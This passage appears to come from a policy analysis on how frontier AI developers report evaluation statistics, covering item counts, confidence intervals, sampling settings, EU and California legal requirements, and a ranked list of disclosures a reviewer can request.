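The gap affects one of OpenAI's better ideas, reporting the expected cost of each success. If each attempt costs $10 and an agent succeeds on 2 of 40 independent attempts, the estimated cost per success is $200. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 1.4% to 16.5%, which corresponds to a cost per success of about $60 to $720. A criminal might be able to afford an attack at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

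OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives item counts for most capability tests and intervals for some safety tests, so OpenAI sometimes reports more than it asks others to report.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to fulfil them, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers take effect on August 2, 2026.

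Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote these three qualities. A result that could easily be due to chance has weak internal validity, so a regulator can reasonably ask for the number of items and the uncertainty interval to assess it. Nobody can reproduce a result without the sampling settings and the number of runs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a further requirement, that elicitation be at least state of the art and match what likely misusers could do. This requirement governs how well a company tests, and the company would have to describe its computing budget, scaffold and tools to show that it had met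 it.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says the detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk. It also exempts from Appendix 3 the lighter evaluations that companies run during development. Companies that sign the Code report to the EU's AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules, so the Office may receive statistics that a public card doesn't contain.

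Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 into law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. The report must include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer would therefore seem to comply even if it reported a result only as a percentage.

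Two provisions could still give the statistics some legal force. Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice, and to comply with that framework. If a company committed in its framework to publishing item counts and intervals, leaving them out could become a violation. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts the civil penalty at up to $1 million per violation.

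Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to system cards published in 2026.

In the table, "implied" means that a company would struggle to show what the text requires without giving the figure.

| Text | Items | Runs | Spread | Interval | Sampling settings | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Minimum | Full credit | Encouraged | Minimum | Partly; temperature for full credit | No |
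| AI 800-2 draft, by NIST | Through item-level results | As a setting | Through item-level results | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| Best practice, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Advice on how many to use | Recommended | Measured through repeated attempts | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| Guidance, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Not named | Not named | Not named | Recommended | Recommended | No |
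| Playbook, by OpenAI | Not named | Attempts and retries only | Not named | Not named | Reasoning setting, budget, harness | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Voluntary route to a binding duty |
| California's SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes |

### Reasons for leaving the numbers out

The time and compute needed are a serious objection to repeating agent tests, because one attempt at a long task can take hours and many millions of tokens. This justifies doing a single run, but the developer should still disclose that there was only one. A developer can calculate an interval over items from a single run, and can repeat part of the test to estimate roughly how much results vary between runs. Four more attempts at each of 50 tasks chosen at random from 500 take 200 attempts, while repeating the whole test four times would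 take 2,000.

Developers also write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, often with contributions from many teams, as McCaslin and colleagues note. But a team knows the number of items before the test starts, and the settings are in the configuration file. Common evaluation software such as Inspect, which the international network recommends, logs results as it runs. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences could meet many of their criteria, and they supply a three-page template. Developers can also add figures after release, as OpenAI did when it extended its card for Astra in September.

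Security concerns apply to some details much more than others. Publishing the questions in a bioweapons test can be dangerous, and so can publishing a breakdown of attack success by technique, which would show attackers what to try. It is hard to see how anyone could misuse the fact that a test had 33 questions, or that an interval runs from 35% to 68%. Item-level results fall in between. A file with a topic beside each score might reveal the pathogens on which a model scores highest, but the developer can replace the topics with arbitrary numbers.

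Details too sensitive to publish can go to a regulator in confidence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public from what they can share with governments and other trusted bodies. Under STREAM, a developer still gets credit for a detail it withholds if an independent body has seen the detail and the report includes that body's statement.

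Commercial secrecy is a weak argument for withholding a temperature or the number of runs, but a better one for withholding prompts, custom scaffolds and fine-tuning data, which take work to develop and which a competitor could copy. Token limits and costs are a less clear case, since they could reveal something about how a company runs its models. But OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report tokens, time and cost, with an exception for confidentiality, so it evidently doesn't regard these figures as secret in every case.

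One objection to reporting an interval is that it gives false precision. The test questions may not be a random sample of anything, and the grader may be wrong more often than chance would explain, so an interval could make a poor test look rigorous. Leaving the interval out doesn't solve this, because a score of 55.78% alone looks more precise than an interval from 50% to 61%. A developer can instead state what the interval leaves out, for example that it accounts for the choice of questions but not for the grader's errors.

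Error bars can mislead readers if the developer doesn't define them. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, statsforevals points out that AI companies' charts very often show one standard error either side of the score. If two models have equal standard errors, these bars stop overlapping once the scores differ by more than two standard errors, but a difference between two separate samples must be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Readers who judge by whether the bars overlap will therefore take some differences to be significant when they aren't. Developers can easily fix this by labelling the bars or using 95% intervals.

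### What to request

The requests a reviewer can make to a developer are listed below in order of value, starting with the number of items.

1. The number of items behind each result, and the number of groups if items are related. If the developer reports on part of a test, it should also give the size of the whole and how it chose the part.
2. The result of every attempt, with arbitrary numbers for the item, its group and the run, and a note of any refusal or crash. For OpenAI's virology test, with 322 questions and apparently five runs, this would be a file of about 1,610 rows. From it, a regulator could separate the two sources of variance, allow for related items and calculate the chance of at least one success in several attempts. If the developer uses the same item numbers for the previous model, the regulator can also make a paired comparison.
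3. The sampling settings, which even a full file of scores can't reveal. They include the exact model version, temperature, reasoning effort, limits on tokens and time, scaffold and active safeguards.
4. The interval method, which means the level, the formula, whether the developer computed it over items or runs, and how it treated groups. A regulator with the item-level file can calculate its own intervals, so this matters more to the public, who won't have the file.
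5. A list of all the runs that the developer performed, including those on earlier snapshots and those it abandoned, with the reason for publishing the ones it chose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already tells evaluators to record the settings they discarded and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, so a developer with similar habits will have most of the list. An outsider can't easily check that such a list is complete, which is why it comes last. It is more credible if the developer registered its plan with a third party before testing began.
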